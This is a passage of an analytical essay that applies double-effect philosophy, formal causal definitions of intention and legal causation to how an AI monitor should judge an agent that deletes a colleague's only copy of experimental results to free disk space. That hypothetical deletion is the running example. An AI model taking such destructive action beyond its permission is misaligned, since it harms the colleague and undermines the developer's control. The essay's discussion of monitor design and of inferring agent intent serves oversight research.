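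The reasoning about the soldier is harder to accept in other cases. Moschella accepts that someone who pushes a large man off a bridge, so that his body stops a runaway trolley before it hits five people, does not intend the man's death either. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, adds that a concentration camp guard could claim that he intended only to keep his job by mixing one chemical with another. If the doctrine allows such claims, only condition 4 can rule anything out, and Chappell thinks this concedes the argument to consequentialists, who already wanted to judge acts by their good and bad effects.

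Moschella replies that condition 4 fails whenever accepting the side effect violates another moral norm, such as fairness, and that it does not require adding up benefits and harms. She tests fairness with the Golden Rule, so a commander who wants to bomb a factory should ask whether he would still do it if the people living nearby were citizens of his own country. She argues that pushing the man is wrong because it is unfair to force him to do what the soldier did voluntarily. She also agrees that an arsonist who burns down a house for money, knowing that someone inside will die, is as culpable as one who is paid to kill that person.

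This reply preserves most of the verdicts, but it bases them on fairness instead of intention. That suits a monitor fairly well, because it can apply a fairness test without knowing the agent's plan. It could ask whether the developer would let an agent delete the only copy of her results to get somebody else's build running. But she might answer differently if asked about the removal of a scratch directory. The monitor must therefore already be using the description that mentions the only copy, and the strict view doesn't settle which description to use.

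### When the harm consists in the means

FitzPatrick tries to preserve the traditional form of the doctrine of double effect. He proposes that a harm is too close to the means to be a side effect when the means constitutes the harm instead of merely causing it. Diverting a trolley onto a side track causes the death of a person standing there but does not constitute it, whereas blowing the potholer to bits constitutes killing him. Anyone who knows that the means constitutes the harm cannot aim at the means and treat the harm as incidental.

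One objection is that people can know that two descriptions fit the same thing and still intend it under only one of them. A cook who buys twelve eggs knows that twelve is an even number, but does not intend to buy an even number of eggs. FitzPatrick could reply that his criterion is a test for when the distinction between intending and foreseeing cannot be applied, so he needs to show only that the potholers cannot call the death a side effect. Likewise, the cook could hardly call the evenness of the number a side effect of buying twelve.

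The more serious objection is that whether a means constitutes a harm depends on which circumstances are counted as part of the means. Being blown up constitutes being killed only under normal conditions, since a miracle could save the man. But if the means may include normal conditions, one can fairly ask why "diverting the trolley" may not include the person on the side track. The same question arises for the disk deletion, because "removing the only copy of the results" constitutes losing them, while "removing a 40-gigabyte directory" does so only if no other copy exists.

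FitzPatrick could answer that the trolley still has to travel down the track and hit someone after it changes course. In contrast, the results are lost as soon as the only copy is gone, so the loss counts as intended in the informed variant, where the agent knew that there was no other copy. The colleague's missed deadline and repeat of the experiment come later, so they are effects. A monitor that judges data loss could reasonably include the loss in its description of the action and stop there. This approach helps less with leaks, where the harm usually depends on what somebody does later with the information. FitzPatrick himself does not claim to have eliminated every grey area.

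### Involving the victim

In 1989, Warren Quinn proposed a distinction between two kinds of harmful agency that does not depend on whether the agent intended the harm. In direct agency, victims are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further a purpose through that involvement. In indirect agency, the agent intends no such involvement, or the involvement the agent intends does not contribute to the harm. Quinn holds that direct agency needs a stronger justification. Bennett's bomber certainly intends his bombs to hit the civilians, and the potholers certainly intend to blast the man out of the hole, so both cases are direct agency whether or not anyone strictly intends a death.

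Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's definition counts some agency as direct when it shouldn't. In one of their cases, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but would feel awkward with Sam there. He makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse, Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him. Jack's agency counts as direct because he involved Sam in something to further his purpose and Sam died as a result. This classification seems wrong even if Jack foresees the crash, as a charitable reading of Quinn would require. Jack would be acting very badly, but Sam's death would not be part of his plan, just as the civilians' deaths are not part of the tactical bomber's.

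Quinn could narrow the definition so that the harm must come from exactly the aspect of the involvement that served the purpose. Sam's absence served Jack's purpose, and the drive to the coffeehouse was incidental. But the terror bomber only needed people to seem dead, so the narrower definition arguably excludes the bomber as well. To cover the bomber but not Jack, Quinn would have to say how closely the useful aspect and the harm must be connected, which is the closeness problem again.

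Another example from Fischer and colleagues concerns a bomb in a library, next to some valuable books. If we ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to fetch the box it is in, and it kills her, our agency is direct. Now suppose we ask her to put the books into a steel case, foreseeing that the bomb will probably kill her. She forgets her instructions, carries off the bomb and dies. She never did what we intended, so what we intended did not contribute to her death and our agency is indirect. On Quinn's account, her mistake therefore makes our conduct easier to justify. Judging the plan in advance would avoid this result, but Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's definition refers to what actually contributed to the harm. A monitor that rules on a tool call before it runs has only the plan to judge, so it can use this solution even if Quinn cannot.

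Whether Quinn's distinction covers the disk deletion depends on what "involve" means. The agent did not need the colleague, and an abandoned directory of the same size would have served it equally well. But Quinn uses the word broadly. He discusses a bomber who needs enemy leaders only to see explosions above a city, an instant before anyone below is hurt. He holds that exploding bombs near people involves them. Fischer and colleagues alter the case so that an optical illusion convinces the leaders while the plane is on an irreversible approach. They argue that Quinn must either call this agency indirect or leave "involve" without meaning. A policy could avoid the dispute by stipulating that acting on a person's data counts as acting on that person.

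McMahan thinks Quinn was close to the truth, but objects to a restriction Quinn added. Quinn wanted to avoid condemning permissible acts that harm the people they involve, such as summoning someone for jury duty, which restricts her liberty. He therefore applied his doctrine only to acts that would violate a right whatever the intention. McMahan imagines someone who sends a wealthy uncle out in a storm to close the car windows, hoping to inherit if lightning strikes him. The chance is one in a million, but lightning does strike him. Asking an uncle to close some windows violates no right, so Quinn's doctrine does not apply to the scheme.

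McMahan's own definition relies on what the agent believes. An act meant to affect someone counts as potentially harmful direct agency if at least one effect that the agent strictly intends for that person

- is itself a harm,
- is, as the agent believes, a harm under some other description, or
- is, as the agent believes, enough in the circumstances to cause significant harm or make it highly probable.

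There is a presumption against such acts, but certain facts, called nullifiers, can cancel it. These include the victim's consent, the victim's own duty (which covers jury service) and, in cases such as self-defence, the victim's guilt. But the definition treats burning an attacker to stop him the same as burning him to kill him, a result that followers of Aquinas reject.

The clause about other descriptions is the most useful one for a monitor. If removing the directory counts as affecting the colleague, an agent that believes it also "destroyed the only copy of the results" cannot excuse the action by describing it only as "removed a directory". Consent also works as a nullifier, but only if it comes from the person who would be harmed, so the developer's permission to free space does not count as the colleague's consent.

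Because the presumption depends on belief, however, it does not apply in the uninformed variant, where the agent did not believe that it was destroying anything important. It catches an agent that reads the note and deletes the directory, but not one that never looks. This may be fair as an assessment of character, but a policy built on it would reward agents for checking less. To prevent that, the policy would need to separately require agents to check before deleting.

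### Judging what fulfilled the plan

Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, presents a case in which knowing more does not change what a person intends. A literal-minded magnate promises to donate billions to famine relief if you go into his zoo at night and shoot the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper. You can see that he is human, but you shoot him because he is the first mammal, and his being human plays no part in your reasoning. Pruss holds that knowledge changes what people intend only if it helps to explain what they do, so your intention is the same as if you had mistaken him for a chimpanzee.

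He concludes that the doctrine should concern what people accomplish, meaning whatever in the world fulfils their plan. Intentions are sensitive to description, but accomplishments are not. If an accomplishment *x* is identical with *y*, then *y* is an accomplishment too:

accomplished(*x*) ∧ *x* = *y* → accomplished(*y*)

The death of the first mammal was the death of a human being, so you accomplished a human being's death. Pruss adds the case of a chief executive who tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and means it. If the subordinate wins it by bombing a competitor's offices, the executive has accomplished a bombing, even if he didn't expect one. By the same reasoning, a developer who told an agent to free space by any means would share in accomplishing whatever the agent did to free it.

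The formula gives the same result in both variants of the disk deletion, because the agent planned to remove a directory, and removing that directory was removing the only copy of the results. Pruss treats blame as a separate question. In his example, Fred pumps chlorine gas into the next apartment to kill a noisy mammal that he takes for a rat, but the mammal is his neighbour, who dies. What Fred did was wrong, although he may be to blame only for recklessness. The uninformed agent is in much the same position, at least if destroying someone's results is bad in itself, since Pruss's principle covers only harms that are bad in themselves.

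According to a footnote to Fred's case, if his plan was specifically to kill a rat, it failed, so he did not accomplish the neighbour's death. By the same reasoning, an agent that planned to delete "a large directory" accomplished the destruction, but one that planned to delete "a leftover directory" did not. This is a weakness because a monitor may have only the agent's own account as evidence of how detailed the plan was, and a small change of wording in that account would reverse the result.

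Pruss also has trouble with the man pushed off the bridge. The plan is fulfilled when a body absorbs the trolley's energy, which causes the man's death but is not identical with it. Pruss answers that the push is still wrong because it accomplishes a grave danger to an innocent person who has not consented. Like Moschella, he relies on a second principle. He also leaves open how finely to divide accomplishments, and admits that if they were as fine-grained as sentences, the doctrine would justify almost everything.

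### Judging by shared understanding

Chappell argues that people have no private authority over what they intend, because the shared understanding of actions settles it, just as the conventions of English settle what a speaker has said. Anscombe had written that circumstances "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit". Someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head intends to kill, whatever he tells himself, unless he has some unusual belief, such as that the gun is a replica.

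This account handles examples well that defeat simpler rules. Chappell goes for a bike ride, certain that it will slightly alter the regional health statistics but not intending to alter them. He also tries for a personal best, which is unlikely on a windy day, but if he managed it, he would do so intentionally. Probability therefore cannot separate intended effects from unintended ones. Distance along a chain of effects cannot separate them either. People who bury a time capsule intentionally put a tin in the ground and intentionally tell the people of 2350 about their lives. They also knowingly, but not intentionally, provide some loot for any thieves who dig it up in the twenty-second century, an effect that lies between the other two. A monitor that included every description up to some causal distance would include some unintended effects and miss some intended ones.

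The standard objection is that conventions vary. Chappell accepts this but denies that it makes them subjective. In his example, a belch after dinner is an insult in Reigate and a compliment in Riyadh, but which one a guest has given is a matter of fact. This answer works when everyone agrees which convention applies, but in the disk case they may not. System administrators may consider everything in a scratch area disposable, while scientists may think that nobody should delete a colleague's data without asking. Both groups would probably say that the agent deliberately destroyed the results in the informed variant, because of the note, but without the note they could reasonably disagree.

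Relying on observers to classify an act may also be circular. Chappell argues that diverting a trolley is not an act of killing because no competent observer would see an intention to kill in it. But experiments on the Knobe effect suggest that observers see such an intention more readily when they disapprove of the act, so their disapproval may determine how they classify it. A monitor trained on their judgements would then learn moral verdicts labelled as descriptions.

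### An unsettled dispute

Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the proposed solutions in *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015) and concluded that they fall short. They also questioned one of the reasons for having the doctrine, that aiming at evil is specially wrong. This explanation is circular if "evil" means "wrong", and false if it means "bad for someone", because in their view there is nothing wrong with intending harm to an unjust attacker. Moschella rejects that example because her tradition forbids private citizens to kill intentionally, even in self-defence.

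Stuchlik (2017) replied to Nelkin and Rickless in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect*. A later book chapter by Stuchlik, *The Closeness Problem* (2021), argues that philosophers have exaggerated the problem and that the doctrine needs no criterion of closeness. By contrast, Lee (2025), in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, finds that philosophers have confused several different objections under one name. He combines two of them into a dilemma, which he considers the strongest form of the problem and argues is still unsolved. It would be unwise to base a monitor's policy on one of the criteria as if the debate were settled.

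### If intention does not affect permissibility

Some philosophers think the search is misguided, because an agent's intention never determines whether an act is permissible. Judith Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She thought it would be bizarre to reply that it depends on what he would intend. In her view, he needs to think about the factory and the hospital, and examining his own intentions will not help him.

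T. M. Scanlon explains why the doctrine still seems right. People use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticize how someone decided. Suppose Scanlon has promised to sell you his house and then sells it to somebody else for more money. The sale is wrong because he had promised. People may be inclined to say it is wrong because he acted selfishly, but calling him selfish criticizes how he made the decision. Scanlon treats the bombers similarly. The rules of war permit deadly force only when it can be expected to bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, while keeping harm to civilians proportionate and as low as possible. Tactical bombing can meet this standard but terror bombing cannot, whatever the pilots intend.

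Moschella objects that this begs the question, because Scanlon does not explain why frightening the enemy into surrender should not count as a military advantage. She compares two cases that differ only in intention. In both, you divert a trolley to save five people, and it kills a politician whose policies you think are harmful. In the first case you only foresee the death, while in the second you also want it, to end the policies. She judges only the second diversion wrong. Scanlon's supporters can reply that the five needed saving either way, so a bystander who wants the politician dead should still divert the trolley, even if the motive is disgraceful.

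FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that critics like Thomson misread the doctrine of double effect as making permissibility depend on the character of a particular agent. He reformulates the doctrine by distinguishing a type of act from a single performance of it. The debate continues, but Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers Scanlon's framework a workable alternative, one that separates the questions of whether an act was permissible, what it meant and how far the person was to blame.

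If the sceptics are right, deciding whether to block a tool call becomes simpler. The monitor needs information about what the call will do, whom it will affect, what permission the agent has and how much harm is likely, but not about whether the agent regarded the loss as a means. It would give both variants of the disk case the same verdict whenever it has the same facts about the directory. Whether the agent read the note would matter mainly because reading it puts the note into the monitor's input.

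Intention would still matter for other purposes. It bears on blame, and therefore on whether an operator should keep trusting the agent. It also helps predict what the agent will do next. An agent that wanted only space would stop after deleting the directory, but one that wanted the results gone would then look for backups. Some morally loaded kinds of action are also defined partly by intention. McMahan notes that the right not to be lied to protects people only against intentional deception, so a monitor cannot enforce a rule against lying without distinguishing lies from mistakes.

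### The disk deletion under each answer

The table shows how each answer applies to both variants, assuming that the agent's purpose in both was to free space for the build.

| Answer | Informed variant | Uninformed variant |
|---|---|---|
| Only what is in the plan (Moschella) | A side effect, but probably an unfair one to impose | An unforeseen effect; at most careless |
| What the means constitutes (FitzPatrick) | Intended, because the agent knew that it was erasing the only copy | Not intended, because the agent did not know |
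| Involving the victim (Quinn) | Direct agency, if acting on people's files involves them | The same on the literal wording; outside the doctrine if it covers only foreseen harm |
| Effects believed harmful (McMahan) | Direct agency, if acting on people's files affects them | Not direct agency, unless the agent thought serious harm likely |
| What fulfilled the plan (Pruss) | Accomplished the destruction | Accomplished it too, if the plan was simply to remove a large directory; perhaps not to blame |
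| Shared understanding (Chappell) | Intentionally destroyed the results | Intentionally deleted a directory; did not intentionally destroy the results |
| Intention is irrelevant (Scanlon) | Impermissible because of the loss and the lack of permission | Impermissible on the same facts; less blame |

The answers differ less on the informed variant than the dispute over closeness would suggest. Under the strict view, the loss is a side effect, but there are still grounds to condemn the deletion. Under the other answers, the deletion is condemned either outright or after a stipulation about files. A designer worried only about agents that knowingly destroy things could therefore leave the choice of theory open.

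These answers differ on the uninformed variant. FitzPatrick, McMahan and Chappell all make the classification depend on what the agent knew or believed, so none of them treats the destruction as intended or as morally equivalent to intended destruction. On Pruss's answer, the deletion is wrong because of what was actually in the directory. The same is true on Scanlon's answer if permissibility depends on the facts. If it depends instead on the evidence available to the agent, the question is whether the agent should have looked inside before deleting.

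On most of these accounts, a policy against "intentionally destroying other people's data" would therefore allow the uninformed deletion, even when the monitor could see that no copy existed. To stop that deletion, the policy should prohibit causing the loss of other people's data without permission. It should refer to intention only for acts, such as lying, that cannot be defined without it.

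## Formal definitions of intention and what they leave undecided

A monitor can enforce a rule against lying only if it can tell what an agent intends. Computer scientists have tried to define intention exactly enough for a program to check, but they have not agreed on a definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, calls this an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook described the attempt as the road to hell. Three of the proposed definitions are precise enough to try on the disk deletion, but each leaves open a modelling choice that can reverse the verdict.

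### Intention in a causal model

Two of the definitions use causal models, which describe a situation with variables and with equations that show how the variables depend on one another. For the disk deletion, let *A* be 1 if the agent runs the delete command and 0 if it does nothing. Let *D* be 1 if the directory is gone, *S* be 1 if the disk has free space, and *L* be 1 if the results are lost. Then:

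*D* = *A*  *S* = *D*  *L* = *D*

Each equation works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. A modeller can therefore work out the effects of an intervention, which fixes one variable at a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Fixing *S* at 1 while *A* is 0 represents a world in which the space became free in some other way, so the directory and the results survive. To represent an agent, the modeller adds the agent's probabilities for the possible states of the world and a utility function, which assigns a number to every complete set of values.

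Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that people intend an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of an action *a*. Write EU(*a*′; *O*′ as under *a*) for the expected utility of an alternative *a*′ when the variables in a set *O*′ are fixed at the values that *a* would have given them. An agent that does *a* intends to affect the variables in *O* if some set *O*′ that includes *O* meets two conditions:

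1. EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′; *O*′ as under *a*), where *a*′ ranges over a reference set of alternatives.
2. No smaller part of *O*′ meets condition 1.

Condition 1 is met if some alternative would be at least as good for the agent were those outcomes guaranteed anyway. Condition 2 excludes outcomes that make no difference to whether condition 1 is met. The larger set *O*′ is needed when an agent has several reasons for acting. Someone who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead might still plant it if one of them were certain to die anyway, so the test has to treat both deaths as certain.

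The definition then adds that an agent who intends to affect a variable intends the best value that the agent considers possible. For example, if a patient dies in a risky operation, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner worked through philosophers' examples by hand and did not test the definition on a trained system.

### The disk deletion in numbers

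Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to free space and 0 to everything else, and the only alternative in the reference set is doing nothing. Deleting the directory frees the space, so EU(delete) = 10. The table shows the expected utility of doing nothing if various effects of the deletion happened anyway.

| Fixed as under deletion | *D* | *S* | *L* | Utility of doing nothing | Meets condition 1? |
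|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Space freed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Directory deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Results lost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Results lost and space freed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Yes, but fixing the space alone is enough |

The agent therefore intended to free the space and to delete the directory, but did not intend to lose the results. Any set containing *L* that meets condition 1 would still meet it without *L*, so condition 2 rules that set out. The calculation assumes that the agent was certain of the loss, so the verdict holds even in the informed variant.

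Now replace *D* and *L* with a single variable *X*, which is 1 if the directory is gone and its results are lost:

*X* = *A*  *S* = *X*

If *X* is fixed at 1 while the agent does nothing, the space is free and the utility is 10. If nothing is fixed, the utility is 0. Both conditions hold for *X* alone, so the agent intended *X*, which includes the loss. The verdict has reversed, although the command, the files, and the agent's beliefs and utilities are the same.

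The two models still disagree if the agent disvalues the loss. Suppose losing the results lowers the agent's utility by 3, so that the deletion is worth 7. In the model with separate variables, fixing *L* makes doing nothing worth −3, so the loss is still unintended. In the merged model, fixing *X* makes doing nothing worth 7, so the loss is still intended. The same holds for any reduction below 10.

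Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found this reversal in a version of the trolley problem where the trolley stops only if it hits a man on a side track. The person who diverts the trolley intends to hit the man but not to kill him if "hit" and "dies" are separate variables, and intends the death if one variable covers both. They suggest that the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. By that standard, the disk deletion needs separate variables, since any agent that understands backups can imagine deleting a directory without losing its contents.

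Before the calculation can start, the modeller therefore has to choose whether to represent the deletion and the loss as one variable or two. This is much the same as the closeness problem, in which philosophers asked whether the loss was too close to the deletion to be a side effect.

A modeller who wanted to excuse the agent could also split the means further, as Bennett did for his bomber. The model would give the command two direct effects, "disk blocks released" and "files no longer readable", and only the first would free the space. Under this model, the agent intended to release disk blocks, and making a colleague's files unreadable was a side effect. The split has some basis, because moving the files to another disk would release the blocks and keep the files readable.

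The modeller also chooses the reference set. Suppose the agent could have moved the directory to another disk, but the extra work would have reduced its utility by 1, to 9. It deleted the directory to free space if the alternative is doing nothing, but only to avoid the extra work if the alternative is moving the files. Neither comparison makes the loss intended, but the second explains what went wrong much more usefully.

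### Paths from the decision to the utility

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition because it can give odd results when chance plays a part. The paper's example is an algorithm that recommends videos to maximize watch time. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm but not one it can bring about. The original definition requires an intended outcome to be the best possible one, so under it the algorithm intends people to watch only when they are asleep.

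The revised definition fixes outcomes only in particular settings, meaning particular ways for chance to turn out. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes in *O* if there is a set *Y* that includes *O*, a set of settings *W* for each variable in *Y*, and an alternative policy π′ such that:

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with *Y* fixed as under π in the settings *W*]

Neither *Y* nor any *W* may be larger than necessary, and the actual setting must belong to the *W* of every variable in *O*. Under these conditions, the algorithm intends people to watch only in cases where its recommendation made the difference. Ward and colleagues proved that, on this definition, an agent's decision is always an actual cause of what it intends, at least in the agent's own model of the world.

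They also proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path of causal arrows from the decision to something the agent values. This result explains the reversal in the disk case without any arithmetic. When the variables are separate, the path runs from the command through the deletion to the free space, and the loss is on a side branch. Merging the variables puts the loss on the path.

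Ward and colleagues give a second version that needs no access to the agent's utilities. An observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If the policy changes, the agent counts as having intended that outcome. The two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

They applied this version to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game about collecting a coin. An agent trained on levels with the coin always at the far end still ran to the end when the coin was right in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin, while an agent trained with coins in varied places had intended to get it. They also tried GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. GPT-4 told a user with symptoms of a heart attack to call for emergency help, but when the user added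 that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin instead. By the behavioural test, it had intended the user to get help. These were single conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliable it is.

Later papers build on the definition. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the procedure to benchmark whether a model's intentions are consistent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to a system's design, counting an outcome as intended if it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. That could help in judging a developer, but not in classifying a single tool call.

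### A logical test for means

The third definition comes from *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017). The paper's program checks formal versions of the doctrine's four conditions, but it replaces the requirement of a serious enough reason with a threshold for net utility.

To check that no bad effect is a means to a good one, the program starts from a set of statements Γ that describes the situation. A bad effect *f* is a means to a later good effect *g* if *g* follows from Γ but fails once the program removes every statement that mentions an object involved in *f*:

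Γ ⊢ *g*, but Γ without the objects in *f* ⊢ ¬*g*

The researchers simulated two trolley cases. Switching the trolley onto a track with one person on it passed the means condition, because the two people on the main track would be saved even if the other track were empty. Pushing someone in front of the trolley failed, because without that person nothing would stop it. The program checked the condition in under half a second in each case. But it derived the agent's intention from a duty to save the two people, which the researchers had written into the model, and not from anything the agent did.

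Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their test is less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object, and the disk deletion can be such a case. Suppose the formal model places the loss just before the gain in space. If it records the loss as "lost(results)", the program removes the statements about the results. The command still frees space by deleting a 40-gigabyte directory, so the loss is a side effect. If it records the loss as "lost(contents(directory))", the program must also remove every statement about the directory. The command then frees nothing, and the loss becomes a means. The verdict in this case depends on how the lost object is named, even though the program uses no causal variables.

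### Counting side effects that the agent expects

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, tried Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition on a plane owner who blows up his own plane for the insurance. With 100 units of utility for the payout and a negative value for the passengers' deaths, the owner intends the payout but not the deaths. Ashton therefore added a second category, modelled on the criminal law's treatment of results that an actor knows to be virtually certain. A side effect is obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a threshold *C*, either given the action or given that the action achieves its purpose:

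P(side effect | action) > *C*  or  P(side effect | action and intended outcome) > *C*

The second test covers an owner whose bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the deaths, though unlikely overall, are certain if the plan works.

This addition makes the verdict on the informed variant much more stable. The agent obliquely intended the loss if the variables are separate, because it was nearly certain the loss would happen, and directly intended it if they are merged. A policy that treats the two categories alike would block the deletion either way, and applying the oblique category doesn't require knowing the agent's utility function.

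Oblique intention still depends on what the agent believes. An uninformed agent that saw only a 5% chance of destroying anything important did not obliquely intend the loss. The test also covers trivial effects, such as the plane owner not going shopping that day, so a policy still needs a list of the effects that matter. If the model has no variable for the loss, neither category can apply.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) takes the opposite approach, presenting a logic in which intending one thing does not imply intending another, even if the agent believes the two are equivalent. An agent that knows the directory holds the only copy of the results could then intend to remove the directory without intending to remove the only copy of the results. This logic may describe minds accurately, but a monitor that relied on it would again need to know which description the agent had in mind.

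*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a simpler test, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without that effect. The deletion would still have succeeded if the results had survived, so by this test the agent did not intend their loss. But the deletion would have failed without "the removal of the only copy", because the directory would still be filling the disk, so by the same test the agent did intend that removal. The simpler test therefore also requires choosing a description.

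### Ways of choosing the variables

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept that no set of variables is uniquely correct. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are true, but the choice itself is partly subjective. They offer guidelines for defending a choice, but they designed those guidelines for questions about causes rather than intentions.

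One guideline is that different variables must not stand for logically related events. A model should not have one variable for "Martha says hello" and another for "Martha says hello loudly", because she cannot do the second without the first. For the disk deletion, the result depends on how the modeller defines *D*. If *D* means "the directory at this address is gone", it could be true without any loss, so *L* can be a separate variable. If *D* means "the only copy of the results is gone", it cannot be true without the loss, so the two variables must be merged. FitzPatrick's test of whether the means constitutes the harm had the same weakness.

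Another guideline is stability, meaning that there is more reason to trust a verdict if it stays the same as the modeller adds variables. In the disk case, the loss stops being intended once it has its own variable, and adding further steps to either branch does not change that, so the stable verdict is that the loss was a side effect. But adding more variables can also make the deletion itself unintended, as the split into released blocks and unreadable files did. The guideline leads towards what McMahan called the narrow conception of intention, on which almost nobody intends any harm.

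*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) considers how far a story determines the variables in its causal model. Some variables are explicit in the story. The informed variant includes the note about the missing copy, so a model without a variable for backups would be inadequate. That is a good reason to include the loss in the model, but it does not show whether the loss and the deletion should be separate variables.

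Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, object to models that build the harm into the action. If "pull the lever" has a death as its built-in effect, diverting a trolley looks like shooting someone. They recommend modelling how the lever moves the trolley and deriving the death from that. They also warn against comparing the world before and after an action and attributing every difference to the agent, since someone else may have caused some of the changes. That warning is sound for a monitor on a shared machine, where other programs delete files too. But for judging intention, their way of modelling actions again favours separate variables, and so the lenient verdict.

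A modeller could instead try to find the variables in the agent's own thinking. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) proved that if a decision maker's preferences over interventions satisfy certain axioms, an observer can construct a causal model, probabilities and utilities that fit those preferences. They also identified when the causal model is unique. But an intervention sets a variable to a value, so the observer needs some variables before asking about preferences.

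None of these proposals gives a monitor a neutral way to decide between one variable and two. A policy writer can still require a separate variable for each loss the policy names. With Ashton's addition, that would give a consistent verdict on agents that expect the loss, but the verdict would depend on the policy writer's choice of what to protect rather than on a finding about the agent's intention.

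### Inferring beliefs and utilities from behaviour

Even with the variables settled, a monitor has to find out what the agent believes and wants. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate the difficulty with two self-driving cars that have the same utilities and options, and must hit either a dog or a person. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify the intentions of a complete black box. Asking the system what it intends would mean trusting it to report honestly.

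Ward and colleagues' behavioural test doesn't require asking the agent why it acted. A tester could replay the disk task in a sandbox with plenty of space already free. If the agent then left the directory alone, freeing space was its reason for deleting it in the original task. But the tester must change only the outcome in question, which is hard to do through a prompt. For example, GPT-4 translated a French text about making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the subject until the user named it, or that the name may have shifted its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

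In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved that an agent's behaviour does not fully determine its beliefs, even if it always maximizes its expected utility. In their example, a medical AI has learned the exact effect of two treatments. Two causal models fit everything it has done, yet they favour opposite treatments for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Its beliefs about harm are also uncertain. If patients do well half the time under either treatment, the agent may believe that choosing one over the other never harms anyone, or that it harms up to half of them. If an observer does not know how the agent's real utility relates to the one it was trained on, they can infer nothing from its behaviour about what it will prefer in new conditions.

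*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a more encouraging result, a procedure that recovers an agent's model of its environment from its policy with bounded error. The two results are compatible because the procedure uses the agent's choices across many goals. A developer could collect those choices before release, but a monitor with only one trajectory has choices from just a single task.

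Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that an observer can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. People can infer what an animal believes because they have a fair idea of what it wants. But a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and changing the prompt can change its beliefs. Agents that use tools should be somewhat easier to interpret than chatbots, since their actions can contradict their words.

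Smith and colleagues also doubt that beliefs always have an exact content. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, an agent that read the note in the directory might believe it was deleting the only copy, files somebody had called final, or something old. If all three beliefs would lead to the same behaviour, there may be no fact about which one it held.

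## Court decisions on remote harm and how broadly it is described

Courts often have to decide who should pay for a harm that nobody intended. In a negligence case, they compare what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, so they usually don't need to establish the beliefs and goals that formal definitions of intention require. They still have to decide how far along a chain of consequences the defendant's responsibility extends, which is a legal version of the accordion effect. Lawyers for the two sides describe the same harm differently, the injured person's to make it sound predictable and the defendant's to make it sound like a freak accident.

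### Factual cause and proximate cause

Lawyers conventionally divide causation into two requirements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. It is a proximate cause if it is also connected closely enough to the harm to make the actor liable. The first requirement excludes very little. In the disk case, the deletion was a factual cause of the loss, but so were the developer's request and the colleague's decision to keep the only copy in a scratch area. The encyclopedia gives the example of Henry VIII's obesity, which was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, though few people would call it a cause.

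Even this apparently factual test depends on how the harm is described. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. On the but-for test, neither fire caused the loss, because the house would have burned down without it. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, avoids this absurd result by describing the harm as the destruction of the house when, where and how it happened. But if the description includes enough detail of this kind, everything counts as a cause of everything else.

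Whether conduct was necessary for an accident can also depend on how the conduct is described. In an 1899 Pennsylvania case, a tree fell on a speeding train. Running the train was necessary for the accident, because the tree would otherwise have missed it. But exceeding the speed limit was arguably not necessary, because the train would also have escaped if it had gone even faster.

### From direct consequences to foreseeable ones

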